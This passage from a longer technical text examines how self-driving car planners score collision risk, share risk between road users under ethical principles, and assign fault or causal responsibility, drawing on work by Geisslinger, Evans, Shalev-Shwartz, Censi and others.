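RSS classes a situation as dangerous or not, but a planner can instead estimate how dangerous each trajectory is. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 adds up risk, delay and discomfort. For each candidate trajectory, it gives every nearby road user a risk score. Its designers then have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to divide it among road users.

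### Probability times harm

Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. To calculate the probability, the planner uses a bell-shaped forecast of each road user's position at each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. For each of these moments, it adds up the probability that falls within the self-driving car's outline, placed where the trajectory puts the car at that time.

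Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible) and depends mostly on how much the crash changes a person's speed. If two road users have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, and their directions differ by an angle *α*, the change for the first is:

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

The square root is the relative speed of the two colliding bodies, and multiplying it by the fraction gives each body's change in speed, which is larger for the lighter one. Suppose a 1,600 kg car hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian's speed changes by 1,600/1,680 of 10, or about 9.5 metres per second. The car's speed changes by 80/1,680 of 10, or about 0.5 metres per second.

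A second formula turns the speed change into harm:

*H* = 1/(1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *k*))

This is an S-shaped curve, close to 0 for gentle impacts and close to 1 for violent ones. It gives the probability of a serious injury, meaning grade 3 or higher on a medical scale that goes up to 6. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted *c*₀, *c*₁ and *k* to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The value of *k* depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. With invented values of 5 for *c*₀, 0.4 for *c*₁ and 0 for *k*, the pedestrian's harm is 0.23 at a car speed of 10 metres per second and 0.93 at 20.

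A car's speed affects how much room a cyclist needs. Suppose a rider and bicycle weigh 90 kg in total and travel at 5 metres per second. If a car going the same way hit them at 10 metres per second, their speed would change by 4.7 metres per second, compared with 23.7 if the car were going at 30. To keep the risk the same, the faster car has to make a collision less likely, for instance by passing further away.

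The harm model deliberately leaves out age, sex and damage to property. Geisslinger and colleagues also treated impacts on either side of the car as equally harmful, because those on the driver's side looked worse in the crash records only because the passenger seat is more often empty.

The probability and harm of a crash both change along a trajectory, so for each person the planner multiplies them at each moment and keeps the highest product. If the products at three successive moments are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.002, the trajectory's risk to that person is 0.004. Adding the products could count the same crash three times.

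### Four levels of validity

The planner generates its candidates by combining several sideways positions with several final speeds. It calculates everyone's risk for each one, then sorts them into four levels of validity before scoring any. An earlier version of the paper by Geisslinger and colleagues names the levels, which are, from best to worst:

1. valid
2. invalid because it exceeds the maximum acceptable risk
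3. invalid because the planned trajectory contains a collision
4. physically impossible, such as a turn too tight for the car's speed

The planner ranks the levels strictly, using a worse one only when every better one is empty. It therefore prefers any valid trajectory, however slow or uncomfortable, to every trajectory above the risk ceiling. Within each level it ranks trajectories using weights, but below the top level it considers only risk.

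*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), the dissertation that grew out of this work, gives an example of the ceiling's effect. A self-driving car follows a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a ceiling, the planner overtakes because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a ceiling of one in ten million and the same weights, the overtaking trajectories become invalid and the car stays behind, without any rule written specifically for scooters, lorries or following distances.

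The ceiling can only exclude dangers that fall within the forecast. Geisslinger found that a one-second forecast was too short to assess overtaking, and chose two seconds because longer forecasts took more computing time without clearly improving the results. But in the earlier street scene, a car that pulls out at once to pass the cyclist meets the oncoming car after five seconds. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, the two cars are still 60 metres apart, so a planner with a two-second forecast may find almost no collision risk. The yes-or-no RSS test gives an earlier warning in this case, because the RSS distance becomes too short after 1.8 seconds.

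### Three ways to share risk

When several trajectories are valid, the planner has to compare different distributions of risk. It uses three principles:

- **Lowest total.** Add up everyone's risk and divide by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle, and it is the utilitarian one.
- **Equality.** Take the difference between every two people's risks and average the differences.
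- **Least worst harm.** Find the most severe harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, and make it as small as possible. This is the maximin principle, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

Harm is usually a much larger number than risk, so the planner raises the worst harm to a power before adding it. For example, a harm of 0.5 raised to the tenth power is about 0.001. Another term discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

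The principles can disagree. Suppose one trajectory gives two people uneven risks and another gives them even ones:

| Trajectory | Risks | Mean | Difference | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.01 and 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Even | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

Minimising the total favours the uneven trajectory, and equality favours the even one. If the two criteria have equal weight, the even trajectory wins. It would still win if equality had only a little over an eighth of the weight of the total, because the even trajectory adds 0.01 to the mean but takes 0.08 off the difference.

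The third principle can disagree with both of the others. In Geisslinger's example, one option is certain to injure two people, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and the other gives each of them a 50% chance of the greatest harm, 1. The third principle favors the certain injuries because their worst harm is smaller, while the other two favor the gamble because it has the lower mean risk (0.5 against 0.55) and divides it equally.

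The main argument for mixing the principles is that each gives a terrible answer in some cases. A planner using equality alone would inflict the greatest possible harm on two people for certain rather than expose one of them to a 10% chance of a slight injury. But mixing does not always prevent such answers. If the uneven trajectory had risks of 0.01 and 0.05, its score with equal weights would be 0.03 plus 0.04, or 0.07. The even trajectory would still win with 0.06, although it is more dangerous for both people. With these two terms alone, raising the lowest risk improves the score whenever equality has more than half the weight given to total risk. The published experiment gave all the principles equal weight, so its planner could in theory have made such choices.

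Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users to keep the scores on the same scale in every scene. But this also makes the risk to each person count for less when more road users are present. A risk of 0.06 to a single pedestrian adds 0.03 to the mean when there are two road users and 0.003 when there are twenty. The penalty for delay does not shrink in the same way, so the planner would accept more danger to that pedestrian on a crowded street to save time, unless the ceiling stopped it.

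Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published comment objecting that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The planner is meant to allow such conflicts and uses weights to settle them. The objection about context is stronger, at least for maximin, which Rawls proposed for the basic institutions of a society. A person who might be born into any position in a society has reason to fear the worst one. In traffic, however, maximin ignores probability, so it can make a car accept a likely severe crash to avoid a remote chance of a slightly worse one.

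### What 2,000 simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared ethical, selfish and standard (risk-blind) planners on scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of planning problems set in cities, on country roads and on motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others are hand-made to be difficult.

The article shows its results only as charts, but Geisslinger's dissertation gives totals for a version that weights the principles differently: 0.53 for the lowest total, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the least worst harm. These weights came from an online survey that asked nine questions about how to distribute probability and harm between two people, neither of them the respondent. After removing anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds, Geisslinger had 247 respondents. Most were men in their twenties, and Germans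 were heavily overrepresented. For 81% of respondents, some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. People therefore mostly answered as if they were weighing these three principles, but their weights differed widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

The table adds up the harm from all simulated crashes. "Everyone else" includes vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

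| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Least worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Taking any sensible account of risk greatly reduced harm. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half as much harm as the standard one, because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also protects anyone it would have hit.

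The mixed planner caused only 2% less harm overall than the selfish one, but 56% less to vulnerable road users. It shifted harm from them to people in vehicles, including its own. The average risk to its own car rose by about half. Harm to people in other vehicles rose from 3.16 under the selfish planner to 4.23 under the mixed one, figures we get by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to everyone outside the car.

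These totals give little reason to prefer the mixture to minimising total risk alone, which did slightly better in every column except vulnerable road users, where the mixture was better by 0.08. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best but led to about a third more harm overall. Minimising the worst harm was nearly as bad as ignoring risk altogether.

The differences are also based on few crashes. Harm to one road user in a crash can't exceed 1, so the improvement of 1.91 for vulnerable road users could come from as few as two crashes. The scenarios are much harder than normal traffic. The winning programs in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36% of them in one round and 50% in the next. The other vehicles follow fixed paths, so one may slowly run into the back of a self-driving car that has stopped. Because the paths are fixed, Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility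 out of the test.

In most scenarios, an observer would hardly notice the difference between the selfish and the mixed planner. But in some, the three principles led to positions that were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. Geisslinger suggests collecting such cases to test how any manufacturer's car handles ethical conflicts. These tests would not require access to the car's software.

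### Choosing the ceiling

In the dissertation, Geisslinger ran the mixed planner through the same scenarios with four different ceilings:

| Ceiling on risk | Average risk | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83 in 100,000 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.38 in 100,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.62 in 100,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.46 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.48 in 100,000 | 12.73 |

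A risk ceiling of one in 100,000 reduced the harm by 21% without lowering the car's average speed. The strictest ceiling did worse, which Geisslinger attributes to the simulated traffic. In reality a car could nearly always reduce risk by slowing down, but in the simulation slowing down could cause a crash with a vehicle that would not brake.

A risk ceiling works less well in a planner without a risk score. When Geisslinger added a ceiling to the standard planner, tightening it from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 reduced the share of moments with a risk above one in 100,000 from 4% to 3%, but very slightly raised the average risk because high risks became more common. This probably happened because the standard planner cannot select the less dangerous trajectory when all of them exceed the ceiling.

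Since harm is the probability of a serious injury, a risk ceiling of one in 100,000 allows an average of one serious injury per 100,000 trajectories. An hour contains 1,800 two-second trajectories, so a car that always drove at the ceiling would seriously injure someone about every 56 hours, which no regulator would accept. The ceiling is tolerable only if the car rarely comes near it, but the planner doesn't limit how often it does. A car can comply while overtaking at just under the ceiling ten times a day, although this imposes ten times the risk of doing so once.

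Later work has tried to justify a particular value. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), also from the Technical University of Munich, borrows the method regulators use to approve medicines, which compares risks with benefits. It makes a first estimate by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport, allowing for psychological effects on what people will accept. The comparison suits passengers, who choose to ride and get the benefit, better than cyclists, who bear part of the risk of being overtaken while someone else saves the time. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) treats the maximum allowable risk more as a setting for driving style. It presents a planner for stretches of road where joining and leaving traffic cross, and examines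 how changing this setting affects the way the car drives.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave both the ceiling and the weights for society to settle, and think that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones. Individual choice is hard to defend, because a passenger who raises the ceiling to get to work sooner also raises it for every cyclist on the way. Geisslinger's list of legal requirements includes a European rule from 2022 that a fully automated vehicle may not put the lives of people outside it below those of people inside. This would seem to rule out a selfish setting, though a passenger could perhaps ask for a stricter ceiling than the law requires. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that legislators already make such choices indirectly when they set speed limits that trade risk against the flow of traffic.

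A legal ceiling on risk would have to specify how the risk is calculated as well as the maximum allowed. The calculation includes the choice between average and worst-case risk, which changed the outcome in Wongpiromsarn's example, the length of the forecast, and the shape of the harm curve. If the law left these open, a manufacturer could meet even a strict ceiling by choosing a formula that gives lower risk values.

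Road tests have lagged behind simulations. TUM (2023), the Munich university, announced that it would try the software on public streets in EDGAR, a research vehicle based on a Volkswagen van, but Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted that October, still described this as future work. The prototype was also too slow for a car that has to decide every tenth of a second. On a single laptop processor core, it needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, so 100 candidates took more than a quarter of a second, and the forecasts added roughly another tenth. Most of the extra time went on calculating risks and almost none on applying the ethical principles. Since the candidates don't depend on each other, a faster computer could process many at once.

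### Weighing claims instead of adding risks

If a planner adds up risks, a small benefit to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* with Ethical Valence Theory, a method for situations in which every available action would harm someone. It assumes that each road user has a moral claim not to be hurt, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to prioritize them. In the paper's example, child pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians, child passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers.

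A moral profile then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked road user unless this would seriously injure the passengers.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless this would seriously injure someone of higher rank.

An injury counts as serious if a pedestrian's speed changes by more than 6.94 metres per second, or a vehicle occupant's by more than 7.78 in a head-on crash.

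Suppose a self-driving car carrying a child and two adults can only hit an oncoming car, a child on foot or a wall. Evans and colleagues simulated this at two speeds:

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At the lower speed, each car behaves as its profile's name suggests. The altruistic car hits the wall, because this would change the car's speed by 6.07 metres per second, which is below the limit. The egoistic car hits the child, because this would change the child's speed by 5.63 metres per second, also below the limit. At the higher speed, both changes are about 14 metres per second, and the choices reverse. The altruistic car gives priority to its passengers and hits the child, while the egoistic car gives priority to the child and hits the wall.

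The altruistic car thus stops sparing the child just when the child is most likely to die. The switch is also abrupt. The car hits the wall if doing so would change its speed by 7.7 metres per second, but hits the child if the change would be 7.8. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has no such switch, because it still weighs everybody's risk together when all the options are above the ceiling. Evans and colleagues call their paper a "what if" study. They recommend neither profile and leave the choice of profiles and ranks to people.

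Evans and colleagues acknowledge that ranking people by age conflicts with the German ethics rules. They suggest that a ranking by vulnerability, which separates cyclists from pedestrians but not old people from young, might comply. Even a criterion that looks neutral can backfire, as in an example they borrow from Goodall. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists does less harm by hitting the one wearing a helmet, but this penalises riders for protecting themselves. If the car spares helmet wearers instead, it appears to punish the others for breaking the law.

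Geisslinger and colleagues avoid such rankings because their harm formula includes nothing about people except mass, speed and protection. But Ethical Valence Theory is easier for the public to debate, because anyone can see that its sample ranking puts adult pedestrians below old passengers, and object to it. A pedestrian can't work out what the car will do from Geisslinger and colleagues' weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35. The results of both methods depend on estimating injuries before a crash, without information about how other vehicles are built or how the people in them are sitting.

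### Readable formulas, uncertain inputs

A risk score is symbolic in that its formula is explicit. Geisslinger and colleagues have published their code, and an investigator could recalculate the score of every trajectory the car considered and see whether equality or lost time determined its choice. The risk ceiling also has the form of a traditional rule, whose predicate is "the risk is above one in 100,000".

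This predicate is much harder to check than "the centre line is solid", which anyone can check by looking at the road. If a car passes a cyclist without touching them, nobody can tell from that one pass whether the chance of a collision was one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that it was no higher than one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 similar passes without a collision. Geisslinger proposes that manufacturers disclose how their software handles ethics, and notes that this works only if people can interpret the software, which rules out black-box neural networks. But his own planner gets its probabilities from a neural network, so a reader of the published formulas can check how the planner uses a probability but not how the network calculated it.

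The collision probabilities have known faults. The bell-shaped forecasts assign some probability to places off the road where a vehicle can't go. That leaves too little probability on the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision there. The calculation covers uncertainty about what other people will do, but not about whether the sensors have detected them or placed them correctly, so a cyclist whom the cameras miss gets no risk score. The planner also ignores collisions between other road users, though a sudden movement by the car might cause one.

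If every probability is too low by the same factor, the lowest-total and equality principles still rank trajectories in the same order, but delay and comfort count for relatively more, and some trajectories whose true risk exceeds the ceiling are allowed. Errors that differ between people can do more harm. In the earlier example, the uneven trajectory gave two people risks of 0.01 and 0.09, and the even one gave them 0.06 each. Suppose the network underestimates the second person's chance of a collision by half, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. The planner's estimates are then 0.01 and 0.045 for the uneven trajectory, and 0.06 and 0.03 for the even one. With equal weights, the scores become 0.0625 and 0.075, so the planner picks the uneven trajectory and exposes the second person to a risk of 0.09. A ceiling of 0.05 would make this worse, because the uneven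 trajectory would appear to satisfy it and the even one would not.

Zheng and colleagues raise the same concern about planners that treat another driver's intention as certain once its probability passes a threshold such as 95%. The car's actions are then only as safe as its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 95% happen 95% of the time.

Tolksdorf and colleagues estimate danger from the other drivers' point of view as well as the self-driving car's, because even a correct probability may be correct only from the car's point of view. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and moves in front, it may correctly calculate that there is plenty of room, while the other driver does not know it is coming. In one simulated merge, their planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and waited for a wider one when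 they could not. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict a self-driving car's movements are still at an early stage.

As a precaution, the planner could apply the ceiling to the highest plausible probability instead of the best estimate. The car would then be less likely to accept a dangerous trajectory by mistake, but it would also brake or wait more often for dangers that are not there.

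## Responsibility for a collision

A planner that adds up risks gives a pedestrian who runs out against a red light the same weight as a cyclist riding lawfully in the lane. Many people would object that only the pedestrian created the danger. To act on that objection, designers first have to decide what makes someone responsible for a collision, and "responsible" has several meanings.

Suppose a driver brakes hard for a dog, and a van that was following too closely runs into the car. Only the van's driver is at fault, in the sense of having broken a rule. The driver who braked contributed causally, since the collision would not have happened otherwise, but did nothing wrong. Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or face punishment, may fall on someone who was not there, such as the van driver's employer.

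Self-driving cars widen the gap between fault and liability because there may be no driver to blame. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving*, 2026), Keiichi Ito argues that society has accepted the risks of motor traffic for its own benefit but left individual drivers to answer for the accidents. Ito would shift liability for self-driving cars to the public authorities that approve and supervise them, with money from manufacturers, on the model of compensation for nuclear damage. The authority would then pay for a collision even though it broke no traffic rule. Planners' formal models deal only with fault or causal contribution, so none of them determines who pays.

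### Fault under RSS

In RSS, responsibility means fault, and whoever did not make the proper response is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a simpler rule, that whoever hits another car from behind is to blame, and found counterexamples. If two cars are climbing a hill and the front one slows and then rolls back into the other, the front driver is to blame by common sense. By the same standard, a driver who suddenly reverses at speed into a parking space may also be to blame.

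Responsibility for hitting a pedestrian depends on priority and distance. A driver with a green light may assume that someone waiting at the kerb will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the driver must brake and let them cross. If the car is already closer than that and hits them, the driver is not responsible.

On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a car must not cut across a runner who has no room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that someone running at 10 km/h needs roughly 15 metres to stop, but their stated values (half a second to react, then braking at 2 m/s²) give only about 5 metres. If a car crosses 10 metres in front of the runner and the runner crashes into it, the car is at fault if the required distance is 15 metres, but the runner is at fault if it is 5 metres. A small error in a parameter can therefore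 change who is at fault.

Roohi and colleagues point out that under a definition of fault, nobody who followed the rules should be blamed, and at least one party should be responsible for every collision. The second requirement is needed because a rulebook that prohibited nothing would meet the first without preventing any collisions. RSS meets the first requirement by definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it also meets the second as long as all road users can see one another. Roohi and colleagues leave this as an open problem when sensors have delays, because two cars may then differ on when the danger began.

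### Avoiding other people's mistakes

Under the fifth rule of RSS, a car that has priority must still avoid a collision if it can, even one that would be someone else's fault.

Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards a self-driving car and fails to make its proper response, which is to stop moving sideways. The self-driving car projects the drift forward and looks for a legal evasive manoeuvre that ends with the cars out of danger and without their having touched. To be legal, the manoeuvre must begin within the limits set by the car's basic duties to everyone else, and it must never involve braking harder than *B*, the hardest braking that following drivers have to expect. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must carry one out. If it doesn't, it has not responded properly and shares responsibility with the driver who drifted.

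The fifth rule of RSS covers only manoeuvres that prevent a collision. Suppose a car with a green light is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps out, and the pedestrian is 12 metres away by the time the car can start braking. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to less than 6 m/s but would not prevent the collision. If the car can't swerve either, the fifth rule requires nothing, and the basic rules let a car with priority drive normally. Taken literally, RSS therefore makes the car equally blameless whether it hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s or at 15. Braking is still the sensible choice, but a rule about harm is needed to require it.

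### The hidden car

In one example given by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, no party is clearly responsible for a collision. A self-driving car follows a van along a motorway at 30 metres per second. Both can brake at 10 m/s². The self-driving car takes half a second to react and does not speed up during that time, so it needs a gap of 15 metres, which it keeps. The van hides a stationary car in the same lane. When the van is 25 metres from it, the van's driver swerves into the next lane.

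If the van is 5 metres long, the self-driving car now has 45 metres to stop. It needs 60 metres, 15 to react and 45 to brake. Another vehicle alongside prevents it from swerving, so it hits the stationary car at about 17 metres per second.

The self-driving car is not responsible. It kept its distance from the van, RSS allowed it to assume that the van was responding properly to whatever was in front, and it braked as soon as it could see the stationary car. The van's driver got far too close to the stationary car, but the van was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether they can blame the van. If the stationary car had simply broken down, its driver did nothing wrong either.

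This does not contradict the proof that there would be no collisions if everyone responded properly, because the van's driver did not. But RSS checks responses between pairs of road users, and the improper response was in a different pair from the collision. RSS could extend responsibility to anyone whose improper response led to a collision between others, but it would then need an account of what "led to" means, which it lacks.

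### Ranking collisions by fault

Designers can also use fault to choose between collisions, not only to judge them afterwards. Censi and colleagues do this with two collision rules in a rulebook. The higher-priority rule scores collisions for which the self-driving car would be at fault, and the lower-priority rule scores collisions that somebody else would have caused. In their example, a car going too fast to stop can hit an obstacle in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. It would be at fault for hitting the vehicle, so it stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

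The researchers tested this on nuTonomy's planner by making it react as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. One was in the car's own lane, facing the wrong way, and the other was in the opposite lane. Both were approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. The planner scored each collision by the car's speed at impact. When it treated all collisions alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When it considered fault before impact speed, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

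The difference in harm was probably small. A car braking in a straight line under these conditions would hit the other vehicle at about 4.1 metres per second, and an extra metre of path would reduce this to about 3.4. The swerve would also have involved a driver who was in the correct lane, so putting fault first is easy to defend here.

But a strict ranking gives the same answer however unequal the collisions are. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the lane, and the car can either hit them or swerve and scrape an oncoming car:

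| Trajectory | Impact for which the car is at fault | Impact that someone else caused |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and hit the pedestrian | None | 12 m/s |
| Swerve and scrape the oncoming car | 2 m/s | None |

The planner hits the pedestrian because it puts avoiding any collision it would be to blame for, however slight, ahead of avoiding all others. Almost nobody on that road would want this, probably not even the oncoming driver, whose car would otherwise be scratched. The manufacturer gains most, because it avoids the blame.

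Censi and colleagues put human safety above everything else, and ranking a rule about injuries above both collision rules would make the car swerve. Designers would need to sort injuries into a few grades, so that fault could still decide between similar ones. The car would then stay in its lane if the two impacts in nuTonomy's test had the same grade, but swerve if the choice were between a scrape and a dead pedestrian. Grading does not settle whether the car should break the oncoming driver's leg to save the pedestrian's life. Swerving would do less harm, but it would seriously injure someone who had no part in the danger.

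Censi and colleagues say their example rulebook fully captures RSS. The two agree about swerving into oncoming traffic, which RSS does not accept as a legal manoeuvre. But the rulebook also gives the car a reason to brake for a pedestrian it cannot avoid hitting, because its lower-ranked rule scores the speed of the impact.

### A discount on risk

Geisslinger and colleagues use responsibility in a milder way, by counting less of the risk to people who are responsible for it. Each road user *i* has a risk *R*ᵢ and a degree of responsibility *r*ᵢ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The planner subtracts the sum of the products *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ from the total-risk term, using the same weight. If someone's responsibility is 0.5, half of their risk counts towards the total.

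Suppose the planner has to choose between two trajectories near a lawful cyclist and a jaywalker, meaning a pedestrian who is crossing where they shouldn't:

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Jaywalker's risk | Total | Total with a discount of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Without a discount, Y has the lower total. Choosing X lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.03 and raises the jaywalker's by 0.04, so X has the lower total if the jaywalker's risk is discounted by more than a quarter. Under X, the jaywalker faces three times as much risk as under Y.

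The discount applies only to total risk, and the planner's other principles can outweigh it. X distributes risk slightly less equally than Y, with a difference of 0.04 between the two people instead of 0.03. If average risk and equality have equal weight, and the worst possible harm is the same in both cases, the planner chooses X only if the discount exceeds three quarters. The discount doesn't apply to the maximum acceptable risk either, so a trajectory that exposes the jaywalker to more than that maximum is invalid whoever is to blame.

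The formulas in the preprint need correcting before use. Equation 7 repeats the total-risk term where, according to the text, the responsibility term belongs. As printed, the two copies cancel and total risk drops out of the calculation. The total-risk term is also divided by the number of road users, but the responsibility term is not. In a scene with ten road users, anyone with a responsibility above 0.1 would then have a negative weight, and the planner could improve its score by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues state that the planner should never do this, so the responsibility term needs the same division.

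Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules, which they detect with reachable sets. A reachable set is all the places a road user could physically and lawfully be at a given future moment. Someone waiting a metre from the kerb could walk three metres in two seconds, but if the pedestrian light is red, their reachable set ends at the kerb. If the planner forecasts a physically possible collision outside a person's reachable set, that person is responsible for it under the traffic rules, but they are not responsible for one inside the set. The size of the discount would depend on how serious the violation is, a question Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research.

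The second ground is mass. Motor vehicles bear a small degree of responsibility however well their drivers behave, because they create far more danger than pedestrians and cyclists. This resembles strict liability, under which people must pay for damage caused by a dangerous thing they use, even if they were not careless. The third ground is how much each party could have done to prevent the collision. In a rear-end collision, for example, the vehicle behind is responsible because it could have done more to prevent it.

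The test based on reachable sets can penalise people who have done nothing wrong. A forecast always gives some probability to a waiting pedestrian stepping out, and if the car keeps to the road, any collision with them would happen there, outside their reachable set. The planner would therefore discount the risk to a person standing on the pavement, and might pass closer to them. A safer version would apply the discount only after someone has stepped into the road. No published test has measured the size of this effect, because the 2,000 simulations did not include the responsibility principle.

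### Measuring causal contribution

Reachable sets and proper responses both depend on rules. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) start instead from the idea that people are causally responsible for what happens to others to the extent that they take away those others' options.

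Their measure considers every acceleration that a road user could choose, in any direction and up to a maximum strength, and hold for a short time. Those that lead to no collision are the road user's feasible actions. To score the effect of one person on another, a program calculates how many feasible actions the second person has, given what the first is doing. It repeats the calculation with the first person doing what people would normally expect of them, such as continuing at the same speed. The score is the fraction of options lost:

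score = (options under the expected move − options under the actual move) / options under the expected move

A score of 1 means that the first person has left the second with no way to avoid a collision. A negative score means that they have given the second person more options than expected. George and colleagues calculated scores for a number of simulated encounters, taking a steady speed and direction as the expected move:

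| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| A robot cuts across a pedestrian's path | 0.3 |
| The pedestrian slows down to let the robot pass | −0.1 |
| Someone accelerates towards a person ahead | 0.5 |
| Someone slows down while crossing another's path | 0.1 |
| Someone speeds up while crossing another's path | −0.2 |
| Two people close in on a third from opposite sides | 0 each |

The crossing scores show that slowing down can restrict others more than speeding up, because whoever slows down stays in the way for longer, although people usually think of slowing down as considerate. The score also doesn't depend on what the affected person does, so it can register a near miss. A car that passes a cyclist at 35 centimetres removes the option of swerving round a pothole, even if the cyclist rides straight on. RSS assigns responsibility only after a collision, so it would assign none here.

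The measure fails when two people close in on a third. The person in the middle has no options left, but neither of the others could change that by stopping alone, so both score 0. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such cases need a measure of group responsibility.

The scores also depend on what counts as the expected move. Anyone who does what is expected scores 0, whatever the consequences. In a simulated encounter between one pedestrian and two others coming the other way, sidesteps in both directions count as courteous if people normally hold their course. If people normally keep left, some of the same movements count as restricting others. George and colleagues suggest that the proper response in RSS could serve as the expected move. A driver who departed from it to give someone more room would then get credit, whereas RSS may count any departure as a violation.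 But using RSS this way would bring rules back into a measure of causation.

In the hidden-car case, the measure would probably not count the van as responsible. The van's swerve left the lane free up to the stationary car, so the self-driving car had at least as many physical options as if the van had braked in front of it. The van contributed to the collision by hiding the danger until too late, but the measure leaves out what people can see or know. It also excludes anything that happened before the period it covers. George and colleagues regard it as a first filter that could flag encounters for experts to examine. It is too slow for a planner to use while driving.

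Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define causal responsibility by what would have happened under other plans. Someone is actively responsible for an outcome if their plan guaranteed it, whatever anyone else did, and the outcome was avoidable. Someone is passively responsible if they could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted the same.

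In one example, two vehicles meet at a junction, and each can move or wait at each of two steps. If both move at once, they collide. Each is passively responsible for the collision, because it could have waited, but not actively responsible, because the other could have waited. If both wait throughout, each is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

These definitions can also miss responsibility that a group shares. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and any two of them would have been enough. None of them is actively responsible, since he couldn't have done it alone, and none is passively responsible, since the car would have gone over without him. Parker and colleagues therefore add contributive responsibility, which someone has if they belong to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have guaranteed it without them. Any two of the men form such a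 group, so all three are responsible. Both of the people who closed in on a third would also be responsible under this definition. Parker and colleagues prove that every avoidable outcome has at least one contributor, so someone is responsible for every avoidable collision.

The purely causal definition identifies a responsible party because it is very broad. In the hidden-car case, it makes the self-driving car passively responsible, because the car would have stopped in time if it had followed the van from much further back. Under RSS, the car is not to blame, because no one can reasonably demand such a large gap. The causal definition doesn't take into account what can reasonably be demanded, so it can't replace a rule about fault.

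Parker and colleagues also show how planners could use these definitions in advance. If every road user avoids any plan that might make them passively responsible for a collision, there will be no collision unless one was unavoidable, even if they don't communicate. At the junction, however, any plan that includes moving could coincide with the other vehicle's move, so the only plan that meets this standard is to wait both times. This prevents a collision, but neither vehicle crosses. A priority rule solves this by letting one driver assume that the other will wait, which is the kind of assumption RSS depends on.

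### Who should bear the risk

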